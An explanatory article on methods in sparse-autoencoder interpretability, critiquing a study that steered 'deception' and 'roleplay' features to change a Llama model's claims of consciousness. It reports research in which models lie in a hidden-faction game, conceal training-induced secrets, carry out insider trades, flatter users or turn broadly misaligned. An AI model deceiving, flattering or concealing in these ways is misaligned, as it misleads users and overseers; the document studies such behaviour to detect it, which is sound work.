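# Good practice in feature-based interpretability research: selecting features, running controls and reporting classifiers

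## How a feature-based experiment works

Researchers in feature-based interpretability try to break a language model's internal state into parts that a person can name, and then test what those parts do. In a typical experiment, a researcher picks a part that seems to stand for some concept, strengthens or weakens it while the model writes, and compares the answers with those the model gives without the change. The mathematics is short, but the researcher also has to make a series of choices, each of which can lead to a wrong conclusion.

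### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Later layers work from these vectors, so earlier text can affect the next token only through them.

In some parts of the network, each number in such a vector belongs to one neuron. Interpreting the numbers one at a time is difficult because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

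The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and only a few concepts are present in any one passage, so they rarely interfere with each other.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the token after A correctly and guesses among three options for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and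 the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two inputs.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is called the dictionary, and each entry is called a feature (or "latent" in some papers). The version below, with slightly simpler notation, is the one that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

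Write $h$ for the activation vector, a list of $D$ numbers. The encoder computes how strongly each of $F$ features is present, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of $D$ weights belonging to feature $i$. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and $b_i$ is a single number that shifts the threshold. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. What comes out, $f_i(h)$, is the activation of feature $i$ on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

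$$\hat{h} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

In this equation $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (again $D$ numbers), $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\,\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\,\|d_i\|_2\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_h$ means an average over many activation vectors, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The term before the plus sign is the squared distance between the original and its reconstruction. The term after it adds up the strengths of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that sum. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Without the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening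 $d_i$ to match, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

This loss has no term for meaning or for what the model goes on to write. Bricken and colleagues see this as useful because researchers can check a feature against its effects on the output, which played no part in finding it.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that reconstruction error can degrade a model about as much as cutting its pretraining compute to a tenth.

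The penalty on active features can also cause a side effect called feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for comparing dictionaries, explains it with a feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, having both active is redundant, and training can lower the loss by including the S information in the "short" feature. The "starts with S" feature might then be active on 95% of the words it should cover and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

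### Labels, probes, steering and ablation

Training gives each feature a number but no label, so researchers have to work out what it represents. The usual method starts with the texts on which the feature is most active. For example, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of tool use by AI agents, collects the top examples, condenses them into a summary of the evidence, and has a language model write a short label. It treats these labels as aids to the reader, not as definitive names. Another method lists the vocabulary words whose output vectors align best with the feature's direction.

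Labels can be plainly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that is labelled as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The feature actually tracks the programming language Dart, and text written to fit the label did not activate it at all. Another feature was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but its real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Both examples were chosen to show off a rival labelling method, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Errors are still to be expected, since methods that write a label in a single pass often don't test it, and they miss features that respond to several distinct patterns (*SAGE*, 2025).

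A probe is a simpler tool. The researcher collects activation vectors from texts with and without some property and fits a classifier, usually logistic regression, which computes the probability of the property as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe needs labelled examples for the one concept it detects, whereas an SAE needs no labels and yields many features at once. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

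To find that out, the researcher has to change something. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction (for instance $d_i$ scaled to length one, or the weights of a probe) and $\alpha$ is the strength, positive to push towards the concept and negative to push away. Ablation instead removes a feature's contribution, so that $h' = h - f_i(h)\,d_i$. Where a feature is inactive, $f_i(h)$ is zero and ablating it does nothing, so ablation can only reveal a dependence on features that were active. Steering changes the vector whether or not the feature is active, so it can produce effects in places where the model would never have activated that feature.

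### The study in five steps

Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes a model flatter its users. Shu and colleagues mention a candidate feature from Claude 3 Sonnet, for "sycophantic praise", that is strongly active on phrases like "a generous and gracious man". To study it, the researcher would choose a model and a dictionary, select features, intervene on them, collect the model's answers, and then classify and compare them.

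Choosing a dictionary also means choosing a layer, a size and a degree of sparsity. Each SAE belongs to one model and usually to one layer. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs and concluded that no single configuration is best, because the ranking changes with the task. Failing to find a flattery feature does not show that the model has no representation of flattery. The dictionary may have missed it or absorbed it into a narrower feature.

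Next the researcher needs a rule for picking a handful of features out of thousands or millions, such as searching the labels for a word. The researcher can then mistake a fact about those features for a fact about the concept. For example, a feature that is active on kind words in obituaries would turn up in a search for "praise", but might have nothing to do with telling a user that a bad poem is good. If steering it changed nothing, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model has no internal features that control flattery. A researcher who tries thirty features and reports only the three that worked makes the opposite mistake of overstating the effect of steering.

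The intervention has a strength $\alpha$, a sign, and a set of tokens on which it applies. If $\alpha$ is too small, the null result looks like evidence that the feature has no effect, while too large a value damages the model in ways that can be mistaken for an effect of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether suppressing features removes dangerous knowledge of biology. They tried many settings and kept only those that left accuracy on unrelated questions above 0.99, because a setting that badly damaged the whole model would otherwise have counted as a perfect removal. They then looked for the lowest biology score among the remaining settings.

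The researcher then designs the prompts, deciding how to word the question, how many answers to sample, and whether the model may reply freely or only with yes or no. If the question is "Is this poem good?" and steering makes the model say yes more often, the change could be flattery, or it could be yes-bias, a rise in affirmative answers whatever the question.

The last step is to sort the answers into categories. In most recent work, a second language model, called the judge, does this by following written instructions. The researcher chooses the instructions, the categories and the comparison condition. A judge that labels every polite answer as flattery will record a change in tone as a change in honesty. A flattery rate of 60% under steering is hard to interpret without the rate when no feature is steered, or when a different feature is steered instead.

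### Three claims that need separate evidence

Researchers often summarize the results of a feature-based experiment as "the model has a flattery feature." That sentence combines separate claims about when the feature is active, what it causes, and what it means.

Evidence about when a feature is active comes from reading the text that activates it. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations of a feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the proposed description). For their Golden Gate Bridge feature, nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. This test shows that the concept is present when the feature is strongly active. Researchers need a separate test to check whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, and absorption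 is a reason to expect that it is not.

Causal claims need an intervention, and features that capture patterns in the input are often poor candidates for it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features separately on how well they captured input patterns and on whether they had an understandable effect on the output. Features rarely scored high on both. Steering worked two to three times better when they discarded features with low output scores. A good causal test also checks for side effects. In one *SAEBench* test, a successful intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French.

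The claim about meaning is the hardest of the three to support, because the same description must fit both the feature's activity and its effect. Bricken and colleagues make this one of their criteria for a useful decomposition, and *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) also argues that a description has to cover both. Even a description that fits both may be too strong. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of features for lying, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

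### Positive and negative controls

Laboratory scientists guard against such errors with controls, which are extra runs of the experiment with predictable results. They expect no effect in a negative control and an effect they already know to be real in a positive control. Researchers use "negative control" loosely. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, found it applied to untreated groups, groups on standard care, and separate populations that should not respond.

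The PCR test for the coronavirus shows how positive and negative controls work together. The test copies any viral genetic material in a sample until there is enough to detect. Fulawka and Kuzan (2022), in *Molecular Diagnostic Tools against SARS-CoV-2 in Poland in 2022*, describe a positive control in which the laboratory runs isolated viral RNA on the same plate as the patients' samples, and a negative control in which water or buffer replaces the sample. If the water or buffer tests positive, something has contaminated the reagents or the workspace, and *Nucleic Acid and Immunological Diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2* advises treating all the results as suspect. If the viral RNA tests negative, the reaction has failed and the patients' negative results cannot be trusted. The laboratory needs both controls because a test that detects nothing would still pass the negative control.

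Hunter and colleagues distinguish negative controls that swap the treatment from those that swap the outcome. In a study that steers a flattery feature, swapping the treatment means steering with something that should not produce flattery, such as a random feature at the same strength. Swapping the outcome means still steering with the flattery feature but measuring something it should not affect. A positive control is a case with a known answer, such as steering a feature whose effect is well established. If steering that feature in the same set-up does nothing, a null result for the flattery feature is no evidence about flattery.

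## A test case: "deception" features and claims of consciousness

When users ask language models whether they are conscious, most say no. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found a prompt and a way of steering that together made one model say yes almost every time. When they steered the model by weakening features with labels about deception and roleplay, it claimed consciousness more often. They took this as evidence that the claims are not an act.

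The paper does not claim that current models are conscious. Its conclusion is about whether their claims of consciousness are sincere. Whether the experiment supports that conclusion depends on how the researchers chose the features, what they compared the result with, and how they scored the answers.

### The prompt and the features

The steering test was the second of four experiments. In the first, Berg and colleagues told seven commercial models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding output back into input, without mentioning consciousness. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of the models reported an experience in at least 96% of 50 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 66%. The three control conditions were a prompt to write about the Roman empire, a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness, and no opening prompt. In these conditions,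 every model except Claude 4 Opus reported an experience in at most 2% of trials.

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so for the second experiment the researchers switched to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and used sparse autoencoders trained by Goodfire. Each trial began with the self-referential prompt and the model's continuation. They then asked "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told the model to answer honestly and directly.

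They steered six features one at a time, at strengths from -0.6 (which they call suppression) to +0.6 (amplification), and collected ten answers at each strength. In each trial of the main test, they steered two to four features together, drawn at random from their set, with strengths either all between -0.6 and -0.4 or all between +0.4 and +0.6.

### What steering changed

The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials under suppression and in 16% of 50 trials under amplification. The difference gives

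$$z = \frac{0.96 - 0.16}{\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}\right)}} \approx 8.06$$

where 0.56 is the share of yes answers in both groups together. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance (p = 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁶). The test compares suppression with amplification, however, and neither with an unsteered model.

The text and tables of the paper give no unsteered rate. It appears in the data on the project page, where Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) give the share of yes answers for each feature at each strength:

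| Label of the feature | -0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 30% | 10% |
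| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 30% | 0% |

At zero strength the condition is the same for all six features, so the 30% probably comes from a single set of ten answers. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. The 96% under suppression is well outside that range, but the 16% under amplification is inside it. The data are therefore clear evidence that suppression increases claims of consciousness, but only weak evidence that amplification reduces them.

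### The authors' controls

Berg and colleagues repeated the steering under the three control conditions, with 20 trials each. The model never reported an experience, whether they suppressed or amplified the features. They conclude that the effect is specific to self-referential processing.

However, 20 trials can miss an effect of steering if the model already gives one answer a very high probability. When a model chooses between yes and no, the probability of yes is $\sigma(x)$, where $x$ is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". Going from 30% to 96% means raising $x$ from about -0.8 to 3.2, an increase of 4. Suppose $x$ is -9 after the Roman empire prompt. The same increase would raise it to -5, and the model would say yes in fewer than 1% of trials, so 20 trials would probably contain no yes. The -9 is hypothetical, but Berg and colleagues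 do not report logit differences, so their zeros do not rule out this possibility.

Another control tested whether suppressing the features simply undoes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Developers train commercial models to deny consciousness, so this was possible. Berg and colleagues steered the same features while prompting for five kinds of content that RLHF discourages, and had a judge score the answers from 1 to 5. With the features suppressed, the average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.35. If suppression undid RLHF in general, the model should have produced more harmful text.

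Amplification and suppression produced different scores in two of the five areas. Toxicity averaged 2.05 under amplification and 1.00 under suppression, while political bias averaged 1.90 under amplification and 1.35 under suppression. Berg and colleagues describe the overall pattern as little to no systematic change. Their control also does not rule out a narrower effect, in which suppression weakens the trained denial of consciousness and little else.

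Finally, they tested the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The model's answers were truthful 44% of the time under suppression and 20% under amplification, and suppression did better in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. This is their best evidence that the features affect honesty, because it does not depend on the labels. But they again report no unsteered score. Suppression may have made the model more accurate, or amplification may have made it less accurate, so this comparison does not establish their later claim that suppression increased factual accuracy.

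### The argument against roleplay

Berg and colleagues argue that the claims of consciousness are not roleplay. They reason that amplifying these features makes a model more inclined to roleplay or deceive, so if the claims were roleplay, amplification would lead to more of them, but it led to fewer. They add that, taken at face value, the result implies that models may be roleplaying their denials.

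The argument depends on amplification making the model more deceptive, as the feature labels suggest. The online overview *The State of AI Consciousness Research* assumes this when it describes the test as "making the model more willing to deceive". But a label usually describes the text on which a feature is active, and Arad and colleagues found that such features often have no matching effect on the output. The TruthfulQA results offer some support for the assumption, since the model gave more false answers under amplification than under suppression. However, a model can also give more false answers because steering has damaged it or because it has started writing fiction.

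The last feature in the table is a useful check because its label is about concealing an artificial nature. The model claimed consciousness in none of ten answers when the feature was amplified (+0.6) and in all ten when it was suppressed (-0.6). If amplifying the feature made the model hide that it is an AI, amplification should have led to more claims of consciousness. The sample answers that Berg and colleagues print from amplified trials also stress that the model is artificial. In one, the model calls itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and others describe its words as a fabrication or a simulation.

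These answers suggest a simpler explanation. If a feature is active on text about pretending, amplifying it may just make the model write about pretending. Such a model would tend to call its own awareness fake, whether or not it had become more deceptive.

Suppression has a similar problem. Berg and colleagues used negative steering instead of ablation, so they did more than remove whatever deception was there. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered features for antisocial traits in the same Llama model and found that negative steering increased narcissism and harmful choices instead of reducing them. It used only five samples per condition, so its result is more a reason for caution than a firm counterexample. Ablation would better test whether the model's ordinary denials depend on these features.

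The assumption that the model represents insincere claims as roleplay may also be wrong, as Berg and colleagues acknowledge. A model might talk about experience because it learned to from human writing, without representing this as playing a part. There would then be no reason to expect amplifying roleplay features to increase the claims, even though the claims would still not be reports of anything the model had observed in itself.

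The experiment shows that these directions strongly affect how the model answers the question, but not that the yes answers are more sincere than the no answers.

### Explanations that remain open

Mimicry of human writing would not by itself explain why suppressing these features increases claims of consciousness, but together with trained denials it could. If suppression weakens the denials, the model may default to describing itself the way humans describe themselves.

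Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such denials through the training of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denial was almost absent from the huge text collections used in early training, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence of a model's inner states than a trained affirmation. Šekrst therefore shares Berg and colleagues' distrust of the denials, but gives no reason to trust the affirmations. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to a model with 70 billion.

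Berg and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that suppression only releases the model from its training. The effect did not occur under the control conditions, it did not extend to harmful content, and a prompt about consciousness was not enough to produce claims of experience. But they accept that they cannot rule out some interference with that training, and that a proper test would need base models, which have not gone through it.

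Their test on harmful content would also miss a change limited to what models say about minds. Šekrst cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. Weakening this effect of safety training could increase claims of consciousness without producing any violent or toxic answers.

Steering might also move the model out of its assistant role. Chat models receive text in a template that marks who is speaking. When Šekrst removed the template, the trained self-descriptions mostly disappeared, and the models behaved much as they had before that training. *As a Language Model* (2026) likewise reports that the chat template changes how a model talks about itself, and that steering can produce the same change.

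Berg and colleagues leave out details needed to rule out other explanations. They write that they "identified a set" of features related to deception and roleplay, but not how they searched for them, how many they found, or whether they tried any that had no effect. They call the six in the table representative. They also report no test with random features, so any disturbance of the same size might have moved the model away from its 30% baseline. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by repeating its steering with randomly drawn groups of features of the same size as the group under study.

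They also do not report asking absurd questions after the self-referential prompt, so the increase could be partly yes-bias. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found this bias in another steering experiment, on absurd questions close to the target question. They print the judge's scoring instructions and describe its results as stable across runs, but they do not name the judge model or compare its decisions with those of human readers.

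### A test of whether the denials are sincere

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested the denials without steering. They trained probes on the activations of several open models to detect whether the true answer to a question is yes. For some training questions, they told the model always to say yes or always to say no, so the probe had to detect the true answer rather than just predict what the model was about to write.

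They then checked whether the probe could detect a trained denial. Models often deny knowing about fraud or hacking when they almost certainly do. On such questions, the most reliable probe gave a probability of yes close to one while the model answered no. On questions about the model's own sentience, the same probe's output mostly matched the denials. For Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of the model that Berg and colleagues steered, the average probability of yes was 0.22 in the model's answers and 0.20 from the probe.

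Kaiser and Enderby also tried a self-referential prompt similar to the one in the steering experiment. After it, Llama seems to have become less sure of its answers in general, including those about humans. Its average probability of yes on questions about its own sentience rose from 0.22 to 0.45, which looks like the effect that Berg and colleagues describe, but on the same questions about humans it fell from 0.96 to 0.62. When they put the questions about the model in negative form, such as "Is it true that you do not have subjective experiences?", it fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the model was about as likely to agree that it lacked experiences as that it had them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32b changed in much the same way, but the answers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b about humans hardly changed.

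*Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) provides similar evidence. Across 30 answers to each question, responses varied more after self-referential prompts than for unresolvable philosophical questions or questions with a checkable answer.

When a model is this close to evenly split between two answers, a small intervention can change which one it gives. That could explain why steering had such a large effect after the self-referential prompt and no visible effect in the control conditions, even if the features have no special link to honesty.

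The probe is less useful for judging answers given after the self-referential prompt. For Llama, after that prompt, it assigned a probability of 0.22 to the statements about the model's sentience being true and 0.07 to their negations, though the two should add up to about one. The finding that the denials are sincere therefore applies mainly to ordinary conversation.

Kaiser and Enderby suggest one way to reconcile their result with that of Berg and colleagues. Instead of stopping the model from lying, suppressing the features may change what it represents as true about itself, so that it comes to believe it is sentient. They propose combining the two methods by reading a truth probe while steering the features. If the probe gave a high probability of yes before steering, while the model still said no, that would support the idea that the denials are insincere. If the probe's output changed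 along with the answers, steering would have changed the belief itself. Such a study would need another way to access the features, because Goodfire has deprecated the interface that Berg and colleagues used, according to a February 2026 notice on the company's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

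## Ways of selecting features

Researchers commonly select features in one of five ways. The simplest is a keyword search of the feature labels, which Berg and colleagues appear to have used, judging by the labels of the features they steered. A researcher can also compare activations between two sets of texts, fit a small classifier, estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output, or amplify each feature and measure how the output changes. Each method scores the features in a dictionary, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones. Because the scores measure different things, two researchers using different methods to study the same concept in the same dictionary can end up with different features.

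### Search by label

In a keyword search, the researcher types a word such as "deception" into a feature browser and gets back every feature whose label contains it. Some tools search by meaning instead. A language model converts the search term and each label into vectors, $e_q$ and $e_i$, and the tool ranks the features by cosine similarity:

$$s_i = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{\|e_q\|\,\|e_i\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The formula doesn't use the activations or outputs of the model under study, so the quality of the labels limits the quality of the search.

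In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked labels against behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, using a public dictionary for each of its 32 layers. Some labels were accurate. A feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on the word "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to track the letters "coff". A feature for Morocco was similarly active on "morsel" and "morals".

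Other labels fitted the texts but were poor guides to the effects of steering. When Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics", the model's example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin at all three strengths they tried. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. They show one answer per setting, so the change to soccer could have come from any small disturbance. They also picked their examples to illustrate problems, so the paper gives no estimate of how many labels are wrong.

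A search can also return too many features. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 with "coffee" in the label, including five in layer 18 alone. For each of the five, they wrote ten terms that fitted its label better than the other four labels, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for the feature about cafés. If the labels separated the features, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own terms, but this happened for only two of the five lists. The labels therefore gave little help in choosing which of the five to steer.

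In other cases, the label matches the concept but the feature is inactive when the behaviour occurs. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 language models play a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know its side. Every model lied at least once. They then looked at features of Google's Gemma 2 labelled, for example, "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech". Four of these were inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature about secrecy was reliably active.

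They also steered more than 100 features by hand in Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Berg and colleagues used. One had the label "tactical deception and misdirection methods", which also appears in Berg and colleagues' table. The model kept lying whether they set this feature to -1 or +1. Steering did affect lying in a few cases. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lies but badly damaged the text, and amplifying a feature for "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie where it otherwise did not.

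DeLeeuw and colleagues ran few trials for most conditions and did not report activation rates. They also prompted the model to play ruthlessly to win, and the model may represent a false statement in a game differently from a lie to a user. Their result is a good reason not to assume that a "deception" feature is involved in every deception, but it doesn't show that such features are useless elsewhere.

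### Difference in activation

The next method needs no labels. The researcher collects one set of texts with the behaviour and one without it, runs the model on both, and averages each feature's activation over the tokens of each text. The simplest score is the difference between the two group averages:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}$$

Features with large activations tend to have large differences, even if their activations vary so much that the two groups overlap almost completely. Cohen's $d$ corrects for this by dividing by the typical spread within a group:

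$$d_i = \frac{\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+-1)(s_i^+)^2 + (n_--1)(s_i^-)^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}}$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of texts in the two groups, and $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the standard deviations within them. A $d$ of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. Other versions compare how often a feature is active, or use mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about a text's group.

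All of these scores pick up anything that differs between the two groups. DeLeeuw and colleagues ranked features by their average difference between cases in which a model carried out an insider trade and cases in which it refused. The top features had labels about securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades, and quantity fields in structured data. DeLeeuw and colleagues take this as a sign that the features capture ethical decision-making. A simpler explanation is that text connected with making a trade contains more about trading. Features for the topic would then score highly even if they had nothing to do with the decision.

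Results can also depend on which tokens are averaged. *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession* compares answers in which a model trained to deceive hides something with answers in which it confesses. The 43 features' average activations differ clearly when taken over the model's answers alone, but the difference disappears when they are taken over whole conversations. A comparison with the base model suggests that some of the features reflect existing language patterns that deceptive training strengthened.

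Testing a dictionary this large can also produce many false positives. If none of its 262,144 features differed, about 13,000 would pass a test at the usual 5% threshold by chance. The 43 features passed a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This correction protects against chance differences, but not against real differences unrelated to the behaviour's cause.

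An experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, illustrates that last problem. The experimenters inserted the direction for a concept into the model's activations and checked whether the model reported the insertion. They then computed Cohen's $d$ between trials with and without a report for all 262,144 features of a dictionary. They kept 11 features with large effects, whose labels concerned self-monitoring, emotion and hedging.

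If these features caused the reports, ablating them should have made the reports less common. With all 11 ablated, the model reported the insertion in 75% of 80 trials, compared with 70% without ablation. In another 80 trials, the experimenters inserted nothing and set the features to the levels they had reached when the model noticed an insertion. False reports fell from 49% to 35% instead of rising. The features may have been active because the model was writing about noticing something.

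The test was small, and the experimenters changed the features only at the latest token, so the features could still make a modest contribution. The model was also bad at the task, reporting an insertion in about half of the trials that had none. Even so, a search through a quarter of a million features had produced 11 with large effects and plausible labels, and neither the effects nor the labels predicted what happened when the experimenters intervened.

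Researchers who steer many features at once often take the top $k$ by one of these scores. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that this is not the best choice. Steering improved quickly as they added features, then levelled off or got worse. They also built 32 sets by keeping the top 50 features and picking another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets worked better than the top 100. Some would do so by luck even if the two approaches were equally good on average, so this mainly shows that the exact order in that range means little.

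They attribute this to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several similar features. One of these may rank highly and another poorly, even though steering with either has a comparable effect. They therefore start from the highest-ranked features and add others that point in similar directions, giving less weight to those that are less similar. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and score that they tested, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. The scores are thus useful for finding the right group of similar features, but less reliable for ranking the features within it.

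### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only a few features. The researcher fits it to predict whether each text has the behaviour, then selects the features it uses:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_n \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_n (w \cdot f(h_n) + b)}\right) \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights in } w$$

In this formula, $f(h_n)$ is the list of feature activations for text $n$, and $y_n$ is +1 if the text has the behaviour and -1 if it does not. Each term is the logistic regression loss, which is small when the classifier assigns a high probability to the correct label. Trying every combination of features would take too long, so researchers usually shortlist features with a simpler score or add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then measure accuracy on texts they did not use for fitting.

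When $k$ is 1, this is close to the previous method. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), for instance, uses the Pearson correlation between each feature's activation and a label based on whether the model answered correctly. For a yes-or-no label and two equal-sized groups, the correlation is approximately $r = d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$. It rises with $d$, so the two scores rank features in the same order, and their agreement adds no evidence.

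With a larger $k$, the methods can select different features, because a sparse probe scores features jointly. If two features carry the same information, one of them is enough for the probe. This keeps the set compact, but a feature that is left out may still be relevant. Small chance variations in the data can determine which of two near-duplicates the probe keeps.

Like a difference in activation, a probe can pick out features that predict a behaviour without causing it. *Among Us*, a study of deception in a social deduction game, found two features that detect deception well but cannot be used to make the model lie less. The size of a fitted weight is also a poor guide to causal strength. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the ten features with the largest regression coefficients in each task, and the coefficients were about a hundred times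 larger than the measured effects of steering.

### Attribution

Attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to a particular output. Ablation would test this directly, but it takes a separate run for each feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing usually work with a dictionary of two million features at OpenAI, so *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) uses an approximation.

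Let $L$ be the model's loss on a completion, which rises as the completion becomes less likely. For each token $t$ of the prompt, they consider what would happen if the part of the activation $h_t$ that lies along the feature's direction $d_i$ were at its average level. (Here $d_i$ is again a direction, not Cohen's $d$.) A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the change in loss as the slope multiplied by the size of the step. The slope along the feature's direction is $g_t \cdot d_i$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_t$, and the step is $(\bar h - h_t) \cdot d_i$. Their product is the attribution:

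$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar h) \cdot d_i\big)$$

A positive attribution means that removing the feature should make the completion less likely. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every token, and each feature then needs only two dot products. To focus on a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. They subtract the second completion's attribution from the first's and average the difference over many pairs.

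The score is high only if the feature could make the completion more likely and is more active in the prompt than it is on average. The gradient alone would select features that could push the model towards the behaviour, including some that are not active in the prompt. Those inactive features may be useful for steering, but they do not explain why the model behaved as it did.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared attribution with activation differences in a model that had learned to give inaccurate health advice and had become misaligned more broadly. They computed attribution from 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and kept the top 100 features. They also took the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. They steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of the features selected by attribution changed the level of misalignment,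 and the average change was larger. They got the same result with 148 pairs for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately.

This is good evidence that attribution finds more features with causal effects. However, the attribution score compared completions from a single model, while the activation-difference score compared two models, so some of the advantage may come from comparing answers to the same prompt. Scoring activation differences on the same pairs of answers would separate the two explanations.

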